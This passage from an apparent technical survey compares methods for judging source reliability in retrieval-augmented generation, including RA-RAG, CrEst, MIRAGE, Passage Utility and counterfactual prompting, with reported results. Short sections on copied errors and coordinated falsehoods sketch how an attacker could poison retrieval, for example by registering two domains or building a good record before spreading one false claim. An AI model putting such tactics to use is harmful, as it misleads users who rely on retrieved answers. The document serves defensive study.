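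Take a yes/no question where both answers are equally likely at the start, and a source that is right with probability p. If the true answer is yes, the source says yes with probability p. If the true answer is no, it says yes with probability 1 − p. Hearing "yes" from this source therefore multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and hearing "no" divides them by the same amount. When the sources err independently, all these factors multiply together. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each source gets the weight

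w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the more probable answer is the one whose supporters have the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. They add that independence is the only assumption that is "truly restrictive".

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Three of the weaker sources have a combined weight of 1.22, so the single good source outvotes them. The odds in its favor are 9 to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 9 to about 3.4, so it is right in roughly 73% of such disagreements. It would take six of the weaker sources to outvote it. A source that guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one that is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so its "yes" is good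 evidence for "no". If all sources are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule reduces to plain majority voting, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also proves.

Most questions have more than two possible answers. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, studied how to combine labels from paid online workers of unknown quality. If there are L possible answers and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, a source that is right with probability p gets a weight of log((L − 1)p / (1 − p)). With ten possible answers, a source that is right only half the time gets log 9, or 2.20, the same as a 90% source on a yes/no question. Two such sources will rarely give the same wrong answer by chance, so their agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right.

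The logarithm is a problem when p is only an estimate, because a source that happened to be right on all 20 test questions would get an infinite weight and win every vote. Li and Yu therefore preferred L × p − 1, which is proportional to a straight-line approximation of the logarithm near chance level and is less sensitive to errors in the estimate.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

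Someone still has to find p for every source, and checking facts by hand is slow. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, extended Li and Yu's method to check the sources against one another. Their system, RA-RAG, does this before any user asks a question, using questions written from the sources' own documents. For instance, a page claiming that 5G networks cause COVID-19 might produce the question "What causes COVID-19?"

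1. For each checking question, the program searches every source separately, and the reader answers from that source's documents alone.
2. Another model scores how well the documents support the answer. If the score is too low, the program replaces the answer with "I don't know".
3. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another, groups answers that mean the same thing.
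4. Each source votes for its group with weight v, which starts at 1 for every source. The group with the highest total becomes the provisional answer.
5. The program estimates each source's reliability, w, as the number of questions on which it gave the provisional answer, divided by the number on which it gave any answer.
6. It sets v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and goes back to step 4 until the weights stop changing.

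The support check in step 2 stops a source's score from rising or falling because of answers the reader produced from memory. When Llama 3 8B received only irrelevant documents for TriviaQA questions, it still answered 49% of the time, and over half of those answers were correct. The support check cut the answer rate to about 9%. In a test with one good source and four that rarely had relevant documents, removing the check lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

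One of the examples in Hwang and colleagues asks when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* comes back. The right answer is November 2017. Three of the six sources had nothing relevant, and the others answered as follows:

| Answer | True reliability | Estimated reliability | Weight (6w − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 11/2018 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| November 2017 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 4.34 |

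Plain voting picks 2018 by two votes to one. RA-RAG picks 2017 by 4.34 to 1.48.

The formula uses N, the number of sources, where Li and Yu used the number of possible answers. Hwang and colleagues justify this by noting that N sources can give at most N different answers. RA-RAG's weights therefore assume that wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, which is reasonable for names and dates but can go wrong on yes/no questions. On a yes/no question with nine sources, one source with reliability 0.9 gets a weight of 7.1 and three with reliability 0.6 get 13.2 together, so the three win, although the log-odds rule favours the one. With ten possible answers, the log-odds rule would also favour the three.

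### How well RA-RAG recovered

Hwang and colleagues built artificial sources from three question-answering datasets. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions, and its reliability determined how often those documents were true. GPT-4o-mini wrote the false documents. RA-RAG estimated the sources' reliability from 200 questions per dataset, and the researchers tested it on another 1,400.

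In one experiment, the sources' reliabilities came from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.6, so they ranged continuously from poor to good. RA-RAG beat plain voting and ordinary RAG, and came close to voting with the true reliabilities. In a harsher experiment, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, which answered 25.3% of the questions correctly without documents.

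| Bad sources out of nine | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| Plain voting | 74.0 | 68.6 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 71.7 | 69.6 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Voting with the true reliabilities | 74.5 | 71.9 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

When one of the nine sources was bad, RA-RAG, which estimates source reliability, did no better than plain voting. As the number of bad sources rose from four to seven, plain voting's score fell 31 points, while RA-RAG's fell 14.

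RA-RAG can work with seven bad sources, even though its first round is a plain vote, because the bad sources split their votes. The researchers wrote nine wrong answers for each question and gave one at random to each source that was due to be wrong. Li and Yu proved that, with enough voters, plain voting settles on the right answers if average accuracy is above 1/L, where L is the number of possible answers, and on wrong ones if it is below. With seven bad sources, average accuracy is 0.28, which is well above the threshold of 0.1 for ten possible answers but well below the threshold of 0.5 for two.

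If the seven bad sources all gave the same false answer instead, that answer would win most of the first votes. Step 5 would then rate the sources that gave it as reliable and the two honest sources as unreliable, and each further round would confirm the mistake. Li and Yu warn that their procedure can get stuck in this kind of local optimum. Although the experiment shows that RA-RAG can handle many unreliable sources, it doesn't show whether the method can handle a few that coordinate their answers.

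Asking every source about every question would be expensive. RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down, stopping once it finds four with a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the average number of calls to GPT-4o-mini per question from 1,000 to 8.7 and the cost from 9.6 cents to under a tenth of a cent. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%. It was 68.9% when the four most reliable sources were used whether or not they had a relevant answer. Initially estimating the reliability of 1,000 sources took nearly 15 hours on one graphics processor.

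Hwang and colleagues also tried the estimation step on real claims. They collected two politicians' statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and posts from a breaking-news account on X that they checked themselves. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini answered an "Is it true that…?" question using the top 20 Google News results. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often someone would be right by always giving the more common verdict for that source.

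| Source | Claims | Share true | Estimated share | Verdicts correct | Always the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| X account | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but the politicians are an easy case because news coverage of a claim that PolitiFact has rated may well report the rating, which lets the program look up the answer. The account's recent posts had less coverage, and the verdicts on them were only about six points better than calling everything true. The estimated reliability was still off by just 0.078, because errors in both directions partly cancel out. PolitiFact also chooses which claims to check, so 0.165 doesn't measure how often Politician A tells the truth in general.

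### Closeness to the other documents

RA-RAG needs several documents from a source to score it, while *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs only the documents retrieved for one question. *CrEst* turns each document into a vector and gives higher credibility scores to documents whose vectors lie near the others.

They imagine an unseen "true" document and try to estimate how far each retrieved document is from it. Let D₁ be the expected squared distance from document 1 to the true one, and δ₁₂ the squared distance between documents 1 and 2. If the documents deviate from the truth in unrelated directions, then δ₁₂ = D₁ + D₂, and the same holds for every other pair. Three documents give three such equations with three unknowns, and solving them gives

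D₁ = ½(δ₁₂ + δ₁₃ − δ₂₃)

Document i's credibility score is 1/Dᵢ. For example, if documents 1 and 2 are at a squared distance of 2 from each other and document 3 is at 5 from both, then D₁ and D₂ are 1 and D₃ is 4. The first two documents score 1, and the third scores 0.25. The assumption of "unrelated directions" is the geometric form of the independence assumption.

Passages A and B should have nearly the same vector, so each would raise the other's score. Passage C, a true account of the riveters, would look like the outlier because it is about construction. CrEst could easily rank it below the passage with the false date.

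The main experiments don't settle whether this happens, because they use ordinary search results without planted falsehoods. The simplest version of CrEst labels each document as having low, medium or high credibility, runs the reader several times with scores from different embedding models, and keeps the answer closest to the rest. Another version scales the reader's attention to each document. With Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on HotpotQA and from 60.3% to 63.5% on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. With Gemma 7B, it rose from 48.8% to 70.3% on PopQA but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on HotpotQA. Running the reader several times and picking the most typical answer might raise accuracy even without credibility scores, and a control with random credibility labels would show how much the scores contribute.

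In one test, Adila and colleagues introduced falsehoods by replacing the right answer in 20% to 80% of the PopQA documents that contained it. CrEst held up better than a method that prompts the reader model to reason about each document, slightly with the Mistral models and clearly with Gemma. But as the share of altered documents grew, the distances among altered documents and among genuine ones converged, and the scores separated the two groups less well.

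### A graph of claims that support or contradict each other

An NLI model is better suited than a distance measure to detecting that 1931 and 1913 conflict. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare individual sentences instead of whole documents.

MIRAGE treats every sentence in the 20 retrieved passages as a claim. It pairs claims from different passages when at least 62% of the words in the shorter one also occur in the other, and the NLI model estimates whether the two support or contradict each other. For the eight claims ranked highest by the search, MIRAGE also searches for rebuttals, adding words such as "myth", "correction" and "retraction" to the claim. Each claim then gets the score

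s = log(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × relevance

where n is the number of claims that support it, and trust depends on the web address: 0.9 for Wikipedia, 0.8 for government and university sites, 0.5 for an ordinary .com and 0.2 for a forum. A first supporter adds 0.69 to the score, while moving from a forum to Wikipedia adds only 0.35. Agreement therefore outweighs reputation by design.

The program next looks for a set of claims with high scores and few contradictions. It adds up the scores of the claims in the set and the strengths of the supporting links between them, then subtracts the strengths of the contradictions. It keeps removing claims as long as this raises the total.

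Finally, a gate controls whether the reader uses the documents at all. If the remaining claims come from at least two web domains and no more than 98% of the links among them are contradictions, the reader must answer from those claims. Otherwise it answers from memory. The 98% limit is very loose, since a set with one supporting link and 49 contradictions would meet it.

The MIRAGE paper includes a worked example for the question of who Alan Turing was. Britannica and Wikipedia support each other by giving the same dates of birth and death, and their claims score 1.22 and 1.40. A university encyclopedia's claim that Turing introduced the idea of a universal machine in 1936, which no other passage mentions, scores 0.64. A false claim that he was born in 1913 and led the Manhattan Project scores 0.34. MIRAGE keeps the top three claims and drops this one and two other false ones. But the difference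 between 0.64 and 0.34 comes entirely from the trust ratings. Without them, the universal machine claim would score 0.237 and the false one 0.243. The example also assigns a trust of 0.2 by hand to all three sites with false claims. Under MIRAGE's rules, one of them, biographyfacts.org, would get 0.65, as any .org address does.

Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on four sets of questions that need long answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote true passages to contain at least one error while staying on topic. The score for an answer combines the share of its claims that a web search supports with whether it has enough supported claims. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.9 when it answered without documents.

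| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE | MIRAGE without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 85.3 | 87.6 | not reported |
| Half false | 53.9 | 83.4 | 69.6 |
| All false | 39.9 | 78.0 | 47.7 |

These are large improvements over ordinary RAG. MIRAGE also beat ten other defences, including one in which copies of a model debate the conflicting documents. When half the passages were false, GPT-4o-mini did worse with each of the ten than with no documents.

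When half the passages were false, selecting claims by agreement without the gate raised the score from 53.9 to 69.6, still below the 75.9 for answering from memory. MIRAGE does best with the gate, which lets it decline to use the documents. The gate let through 87% of the all-true sets, 49% of the mixed ones and none of the all-false ones. Every answer in the all-false condition therefore came from memory, and Eletter and colleagues attribute the small gain over 75.9 to a more cautious prompt.

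The two-domain rule seems to be the main reason such a loose gate blocked every all-false set. Removing it lowered the all-false score from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the contradiction limit lowered it only to 74.2. This is puzzling because rewriting a passage shouldn't change which website it came from. The way the false passages were written may explain it. Their prompt forbade web addresses, and MIRAGE assigns any passage without an address to a domain called "unknown". If the rewritten passages didn't keep the originals' addresses, all 20 would count as one domain and fail automatically, regardless of their content. Rerunning the test with the original addresses attached to every false passage would test this explanation.

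### Copied errors

All four methods treat agreement as evidence because independent sources rarely make the same mistake, but sources on the web copy each other. Suppose six sites are each right 60% of the time, and five of them copy an error from the sixth. The log-odds rule gives the six a total weight of 2.43, enough to outvote a source that is right 90% of the time, even though they provide only one site's worth of evidence, or 0.41.

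Even mild dependence greatly reduces the value of adding voters. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that n voters whose errors have a correlation of γ are worth only about n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, ten voters are worth about five independent ones, and a thousand are worth about ten.

Most recent measurements of shared errors come from language models, not websites. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Websites may share errors more or less often than this, but the two problems increasingly overlap because language models now write some websites. Hwang and colleagues cite a report that the search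 company Perplexity had drawn misinformation from AI-generated spam blogs. Blogs written by similar models could easily share misconceptions without copying one another.

None of the four methods detects copying, and some reward it. The count by Weller and colleagues rises with every duplicate passage. CrEst's formula gives two identical documents a distance of zero from the truth, regardless of their content. MIRAGE compares only sentences that share most of their words, so a verbatim copy is always compared, while an independent report in different words may not be. RA-RAG credits two sources for matching even if one is a copy of the other.

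A partial remedy is to measure the dependence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models and uses it to choose how many votes to require before accepting an answer. But fitting the model requires questions with known answers, a requirement RA-RAG was designed to avoid, and a correlation measured on old questions may not hold when a new rumour spreads.

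### Coordinated falsehoods

Someone who wants to plant a falsehood can create the agreement themselves. Registering two domains is enough to meet MIRAGE's diversity rule. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation repeated across sources may look trustworthy, but their tests don't measure this, because the false passages were rewritten separately and their errors would often conflict. Adila and colleagues say that CrEst can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, which may be true of an average search but not of a topic that someone has targeted.

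Weller and colleagues take the most direct approach, searching for passages the attacker hasn't altered. This fails if no correct passage remains.

RA-RAG gives some protection against coordinated sites that are new or have a bad record, because their low weights make them harmless in small numbers. An attacker could get around this by publishing accurate material until the sites had high ratings, then using them to spread one false claim.

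### When the minority is right

Suppose the Vellmoor Bridge closes for repairs this morning. Nineteen older pages say it is open, and one news report says it is closed. The older pages were correct when written, and they agree because they come from the same period. None of the four scores takes a document's date into account, so all of them would be higher for the outdated answer. Searching with more questions would probably turn up more old pages.

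A lone specialist has the same problem. MIRAGE's low weight for trust is meant to stop one reputable but false page from overriding all the others, but it has the same effect on a reputable page that is correct. If the two are equally relevant, a forum post with one supporter outscores an unsupported sentence from Wikipedia.

RA-RAG is the only one of the four that can favor a minority of sources because of their record, as in the *Shameless* example. But it measures that record by agreement with the weighted majority. A newspaper that is regularly first to report changes would disagree with slower sources on questions about those changes, so its estimated reliability would fall.

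### Reliable sources that change

A stored reputation goes out of date. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a trusted account that hackers take over and use to spread false information. RA-RAG would keep giving the account a high weight until it next estimates the weights. They recommend periodic updates and suggest continuous ones as future work. Recalculating the weights takes less than 0.2 seconds even for 1,000 sources, so generating and checking the answers takes nearly all of the 15 hours.

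CrEst and the method of Weller and colleagues keep no record of how reliable each source has been, so they have nothing to update, but they also can't give more weight to a source with a good record. MIRAGE assigns fixed trust ratings by type of web address, so a hijacked university page would keep its rating of 0.8, though it would still need support from other claims to score well.

Sources can also disagree without any of them being unreliable. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) compares transplant-patient handbooks from different institutions and finds that the answer to a patient's question can depend on which handbook the search returns. A vote among the handbooks would give the most common advice, but a patient needs the advice of their own hospital. It would also give handbooks in the minority low credibility scores, even though they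 describe their own hospitals' rules correctly.

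## Scores from how a passage changes the reader's answer

Some methods measure how a passage changes the reader's answer, whether or not the passage is true. They do this because a true passage can still mislead the reader, as C does, and a false claim can be harmless, like the one in D about the bridge's length. These methods work without a second source or a judge that has the facts, but they need a way to tell whether the change improves the answer.

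### Passage Utility

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata score a passage by how well one particular reader does with it. To make training data, they took questions with known answers, retrieved five passages for each and ran the reader on every passage separately. Each run gives two numbers. Accuracy, a, is 1 if another language model judges the answer correct and 0 if not. Entailment, e, runs from 0 to 1 and is an NLI model's estimate of how strongly the passage supports the answer. The passage's utility is the average of the two:

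utility = (a + e) / 2

The bridge passages might give these values:

| Passage and reader | Answer | a | e | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reader that doesn't know the date | 1931 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, reader that doesn't know the date | 1913 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, reader that doesn't know the date | 1930 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| E, reader that knows the date | 1931 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The counterfactual passage B gets half marks because the reader's wrong answer agrees with it. B therefore scores well above C, and the same as a page about a cattle fair that doesn't change a correct answer.

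A small model built on BERT, an early language model, then learns to predict utility from the question and the passage. It trains on two losses:

- The ranking loss compares two passages for the same question. It is max(0, m − (v₁ − v₂)), where v₁ is the predicted score of the more useful passage, v₂ is the score of the other and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.5 and scores of 1.2 and 1.0, the loss is 0.3. It falls to zero once the scores are at least 0.5 apart.
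- The classification loss is low when the score, converted to a probability, is close to a. It ignores entailment, so it treats B as a plain failure.

Accuracy mattered much more than entailment. When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata based the ranking loss on entailment alone, the average AUROC for the reader Gemma2-9B fell from 0.79 to 0.71, which was lower than the 0.77 it had with no ranking loss.

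Once trained, the small model scores each retrieved passage without the answer key or trial runs of the reader. The highest score in the set is the confidence in the reader's answer. Taking the maximum makes sense for ordinary search results, where one good passage is often enough, but less so when the set mixes true and false passages. If A scores high, the confidence is high, even if B leads the reader to answer 1913.

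Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata compared this confidence with methods that query the reader itself. Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The p(true) method prompts the reader with its own answer and ten sampled ones to judge whether its answer is true, then uses the probability of "True" as the score. The table gives each method's AUROC for detecting Gemma2-9B's wrong answers.

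| Question set | Semantic entropy | p(true) | Passage Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| WebQuestions | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SQuAD | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| PopQA | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| RefuNQ | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The gap between Passage Utility and p(true) is largest on RefuNQ, which includes questions about things that don't exist, such as who does the voice-over in "the Requirtion". The reader tends to answer these questions anyway and then rate its own answers as correct. The small model behind Passage Utility presumably detects that none of the passages fits the question. Passage Utility also takes much less compute, since it needs five passes through a far smaller model, while p(true) needs eleven generated answers and a long prompt with twenty worked examples.

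But with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, p(true) did better than the small model on TriviaQA, scoring 0.88 against 0.78. The small model also has to be trained for each reader and each kind of question. A version trained only on SQuAD did as well as before on TriviaQA, but its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.57 on WebQuestions.

A system can also use the scores to choose which passages to give the reader. Given ten passages, Gemma2-9B averaged 67% accuracy whether the search engine or the utility score ordered them. Given only the top five, three or one, it was more accurate when the utility score ranked them. Gemma2-27B was right on 65% of all questions, and its accuracy rose to 74% when it declined to answer the fifth in which it had the least confidence.

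All the passages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with no planted misinformation. In that copy, a passage that directly states an opening year nearly always gives the right one. A small model trained on such passages would probably learn that they are useful and score B almost the same as A, since the two differ only by a pair of swapped digits. Training it on altered passages might help, but would make it much like the trained detectors that check a passage for signs of tampering.

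One of the failures that Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata describe suggests how utility scores could mislead. The question was which magazine with a yellow border first appeared in September 1888. The answer is *National Geographic*, but the search returned a passage about *The Yellow Book*, a London quarterly of the 1890s. The passage received high utility scores, and the reader answered "The Yellow Book" every time they sampled it. The passage was true, but the answer was wrong, and neither the utility scores nor disagreement among the samples revealed the error.

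### Asking the reader to doubt its passages

A program can also test an answer by asking the reader to reconsider it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call their version counterfactual prompting in *Controlling Risk of Retrieval-augmented Generation*. The reader first answers from the retrieved passages as usual. It then answers again under two separate prompts, one asking it to suppose that the passages were of poor quality and the other that it had used them badly. If the answer stays the same both times, the program keeps it. If the answer changes both times, the program discards it and declines to reply. If it changes only once, the program prompts the reader again about the possible cause of error, and the reader makes the final decision.

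To illustrate their measures, suppose a reader answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and the program keeps 40 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones.

- Risk is the share of kept answers that are wrong: 10 out of 50, or 20%.
- Carefulness is the share of wrong answers that the program discards: 30 out of 40, or 75%.
- Coverage is the share of all answers that it keeps: 50%.
- Alignment is the share of correct decisions, counting right answers kept and wrong ones discarded: 70 out of 100, or 70%.

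A program can lower its risk by discarding more, so risk has to be judged together with coverage. The table compares counterfactual prompting with the strongest of the three rival methods, which lets the reader reply "unknown" if it can't answer from the information given.

| Reader and questions | Method | Risk (%) | Carefulness (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | "Unknown" option | 22.0 | 33.9 | 86.4 |
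| | Counterfactual prompting | 19.0 | 52.9 | 71.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | "Unknown" option | 42.6 | 28.6 | 82.6 |
| | Counterfactual prompting | 38.2 | 53.0 | 60.7 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | "Unknown" option | 16.2 | 57.3 | 75.5 |
| | Counterfactual prompting | 14.9 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | "Unknown" option | 34.7 | 55.2 | 65.3 |
| | Counterfactual prompting | 35.2 | 62.9 | 53.2 |

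Counterfactual prompting catches more wrong answers in every setting, but it also discards right ones. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, these figures imply that it discarded about 30% of the right answers, against 14% for the "unknown" option, and the answers it kept were slightly more likely to be wrong. The "unknown" option was better there on every measure except carefulness.

In a smaller test with GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the challenge that blamed the passages led the program to discard 83% of the wrong answers but keep only 52.5% of all answers. With the challenge that blamed the reader's use of the passages, the program discarded 61% of the wrong answers and kept 71% of all answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reader gives in when someone questions its passages because it can't judge their quality.

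That is a problem for catching false passages, which their tests didn't include. If the reader has just answered 1913 from passage B but learned in training that the bridge opened in 1931, the challenge may make it switch to 1931, and the change exposes the error. If it didn't learn the date, it will either repeat 1913 or abandon it, and it would probably treat a correct answer from passage A the same way. The challenge also covers the whole set of passages, so a changed answer doesn't show which passage caused the error.

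### Altering the question

A search for who played the lead role in *The Dark Knight* may return many reviews praising Heath Ledger, who played the villain. The reviews rank high because they mention the film, the acting and the star, and the reader may answer Ledger instead of Christian Bale. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this the Correlation Trap. Its method, CF-RAG, looks for passages that answer the question asked rather than a similar one.

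The film example and the details of the method come from an online summary, PaperNotes' *Counterfactual Reasoning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. CF-RAG first writes three altered questions on the same topic with different answers, such as "Who played the main villain in *The Dark Knight*?" It searches for each of them as well as for the original. A reranker then scores how well every passage matches every question, and the passage gets

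match with the original question − best match with any altered question

For example, a passage naming Bale as the lead might score 0.9 on the original question and 0.3 on the question about the villain, for a difference of 0.6. A review of Ledger's performance might score 0.7 and 0.9, for a difference of −0.2. CF-RAG groups the passages by topic and drafts several answers from different selections of them. It then picks a draft based partly on these score differences and partly on whether the draft agrees with its own evidence.

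With Llama-3-8B as the reader, exact match on HotpotQA rose from 36.0 with ordinary RAG to 88.6 with CF-RAG. The baseline may be weak, since ordinary RAG with a similar reader scored 49.9 on clean documents in the ReliableRAG tests. Without the difference score, CF-RAG still reached 73.2, so about 70% of the gain came from its other parts. In a harder test with 16 distracting passages, ordinary RAG scored 8.6 and CF-RAG scored 60.6.

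Those distractors were similar to the question but irrelevant to it. For the bridge, CF-RAG might generate questions about when construction began or when the bridge closed for repairs. Passage C would then score lower because it answers the construction question better than the original one. The score would not distinguish passages A and B, because both answer the same question and the reranker measures only relevance, not correctness.

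*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) also alters the question to imitate users' biases, and favours documents that keep the answer the same. A plain statement that the bridge opened in 1913 should keep the answer as stable as one that gives the date as 1931.

### Same effect, opposite direction

A passage that strongly affects the reader's answer can make it better or worse, which Kim (2026), in *Entropic Context Shaping*, calls the direction problem. If the reader is asked where the 2021 Super Bowl took place, one passage might correctly say Tampa, Florida, and another might wrongly say Glendale, Arizona. Both can have a large effect on the answer, so a filter that selects passages only by the size of their effect would keep both.

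The usual measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of its probability with the passage divided by its probability without it, weight this by the probability with the passage, and add up the results. The bridge passages might give a reader these probabilities:

| | 1931 | 1913 | Any other answer | KL divergence | Change in log-probability of 1931 |
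|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | | |
| Passage A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.43 | +1.79 |
| Passage B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.43 | −1.10 |

The two shifts are equally large, and the reader ends up equally sure of its answer, at 90%. Only the last column separates the passages. It is Kim's measure of usefulness, apart from a small penalty for length:

log P(right answer, with the passage) − log P(right answer, without it)

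But the formula only works if you know the right answer. Someone who believed that the bridge opened in 1913 would calculate +1.79 for B and −1.10 for A, and throw away the true passage. Kim suggests using the formula where the answers are already known, for instance to compare search systems or clean up training data.

For live questions, Kim drops the formula and asks the model whether, to its knowledge, the passage is accurate. This is an ordinary language-model judge, with the circularity described earlier. Kim describes this version as less accurate and reports no results for it, so the remedy is untested on live questions, the case that matters for filtering.

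Kim's tests don't show whether the method can identify false passages. The task was to find the parts of long conversations that help answer a question, and the score was the KL divergence, which measures how much the reader's answer changes but not in which direction. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked out individual turns with an F1 of 0.265, compared with 0.154 for simple word matching. With Qwen2.5-7B, its F1 was 0.020. When the task was to pick whole sessions, word matching scored 0.649 and Kim's method scored about 0.15 with either model.

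A program could give the change a direction by using the reader's answer without passages as the reference. Setiawan's rule does this by declining to answer whenever the reader's answers with and without passages conflict, but it also withholds many correct answers.

Comparing answers with and without a passage also fails if the search returns two copies of B. Removing one copy leaves the other in the prompt, so the answer stays 1913 and each copy looks harmless. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata avoid this in their training data by running the reader on one passage at a time, but that method misses effects that depend on several passages together.

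The size of a passage's effect on the answer still helps in deciding what to check. If neither removing the cattle-fair passage nor showing it alone changes the answer, nobody needs to verify the date of the fair. A slow fact-check can be limited to the passages that give an opening year, but it is still needed to determine which year is right.

### Do misled answers look uncertain?

The reader's confidence would offer a way around the direction problem if it were lower when a passage had misled the reader. Several measurements from 2026 are relevant, although none directly compares confidence in misled and correct answers.

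In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B three passages for each of 100 TruthfulQA questions. The clean passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false ones in an encyclopedic style. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly from memory but got wrong with the passages.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
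|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o started with 74 correct answers, so it lost about 28 of them with clean passages and 42 with false ones. The false passages can account for only about 14 of the 42 losses. The other 28 probably occurred because the passages didn't contain the answer, since Yigit-Sert selected passages automatically and counted any reply without the correct fact as wrong.

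Yigit-Sert also rated by hand how sure each reply sounded, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.61 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones, and Llama's averaged 1.59 points higher. The misled answers must therefore have averaged at least about 1.6, and the wrong answers from clean passages at most about 0.4. Many of these low-scoring answers may have been admissions that the passages didn't contain the answer, which would exaggerate the contrast. But the misled answers were still near the top of the scale, so correct answers couldn't have scored much higher. With one false passage among three, the increase was 1.17 points for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama.

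Wording is only a rough guide to a model's probabilities. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured these probabilities by turning eight datasets into multiple-choice questions. For each question, they used conformal prediction (explained in the next section) to list enough options that the right one would be included about 90% of the time. A longer list means the reader is less certain. RAG methods with higher average accuracy tended to produce shorter lists, with a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and list length.

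That correlation compares whole systems, but a filter has to work on single answers. On a set of health claims with three options each, ordinary RAG with Llama 3.1 8B was right on 88% of the questions that the reader could answer by itself and on 27% of the others, which is worse than guessing. The lists averaged 2.59 options for the first group and 2.69 for the second, so the reader was barely less certain on the second. Lists that are already close to three options can't grow much, however, and the contrast was clearer on general-knowledge questions from the CRAG dataset, where accuracy was 82% and 50% and the lists averaged 2.08 and 2.55 options.

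When Nguyen and colleagues added ten irrelevant documents to a task about matching code changes with descriptions, ordinary RAG's accuracy fell from 76% to 22%, and most of the RAG methods also became less certain. They did not add relevant documents containing false claims, so the result applies to documents like the cattle-fair page and not to B.

They also found that a misleading prompt could lower accuracy without any change to the passages. When they showed the reader its own confidence figures with the highest swapped with a lower one, ordinary RAG's accuracy on olympiad mathematics fell from 40% to 29%. This is another reason to be careful with methods like counterfactual prompting, which treat a change of answer under pressure as a sign of weak evidence.

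Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared the reader's hidden state just before it answered, with and without a document. Documents containing the right answer or evidence for it barely changed this state, and answers written with them usually had a higher probability than answers written without any document. Yeh and Li interpret this as the documents confirming information already stored in the reader. Documents on unrelated topics changed the state most, and the reader then tended to decline to answer. Gemma3-27B, for example, refused 97.6% of the TriviaQA questions that it could have answered without a document. This is hard to reconcile with Kim's theoretical argument that an irrelevant passage should hardly change the answer.

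Documents that were on topic but unhelpful were harder to distinguish from helpful ones in the reader's hidden states. The two groups overlapped until the late layers and didn't separate fully even in the last one. Even with a helpful document, Gemma3-27B was wrong 27.8% of the time on questions it couldn't answer from memory, and it declined to answer only 7.0% of the time.

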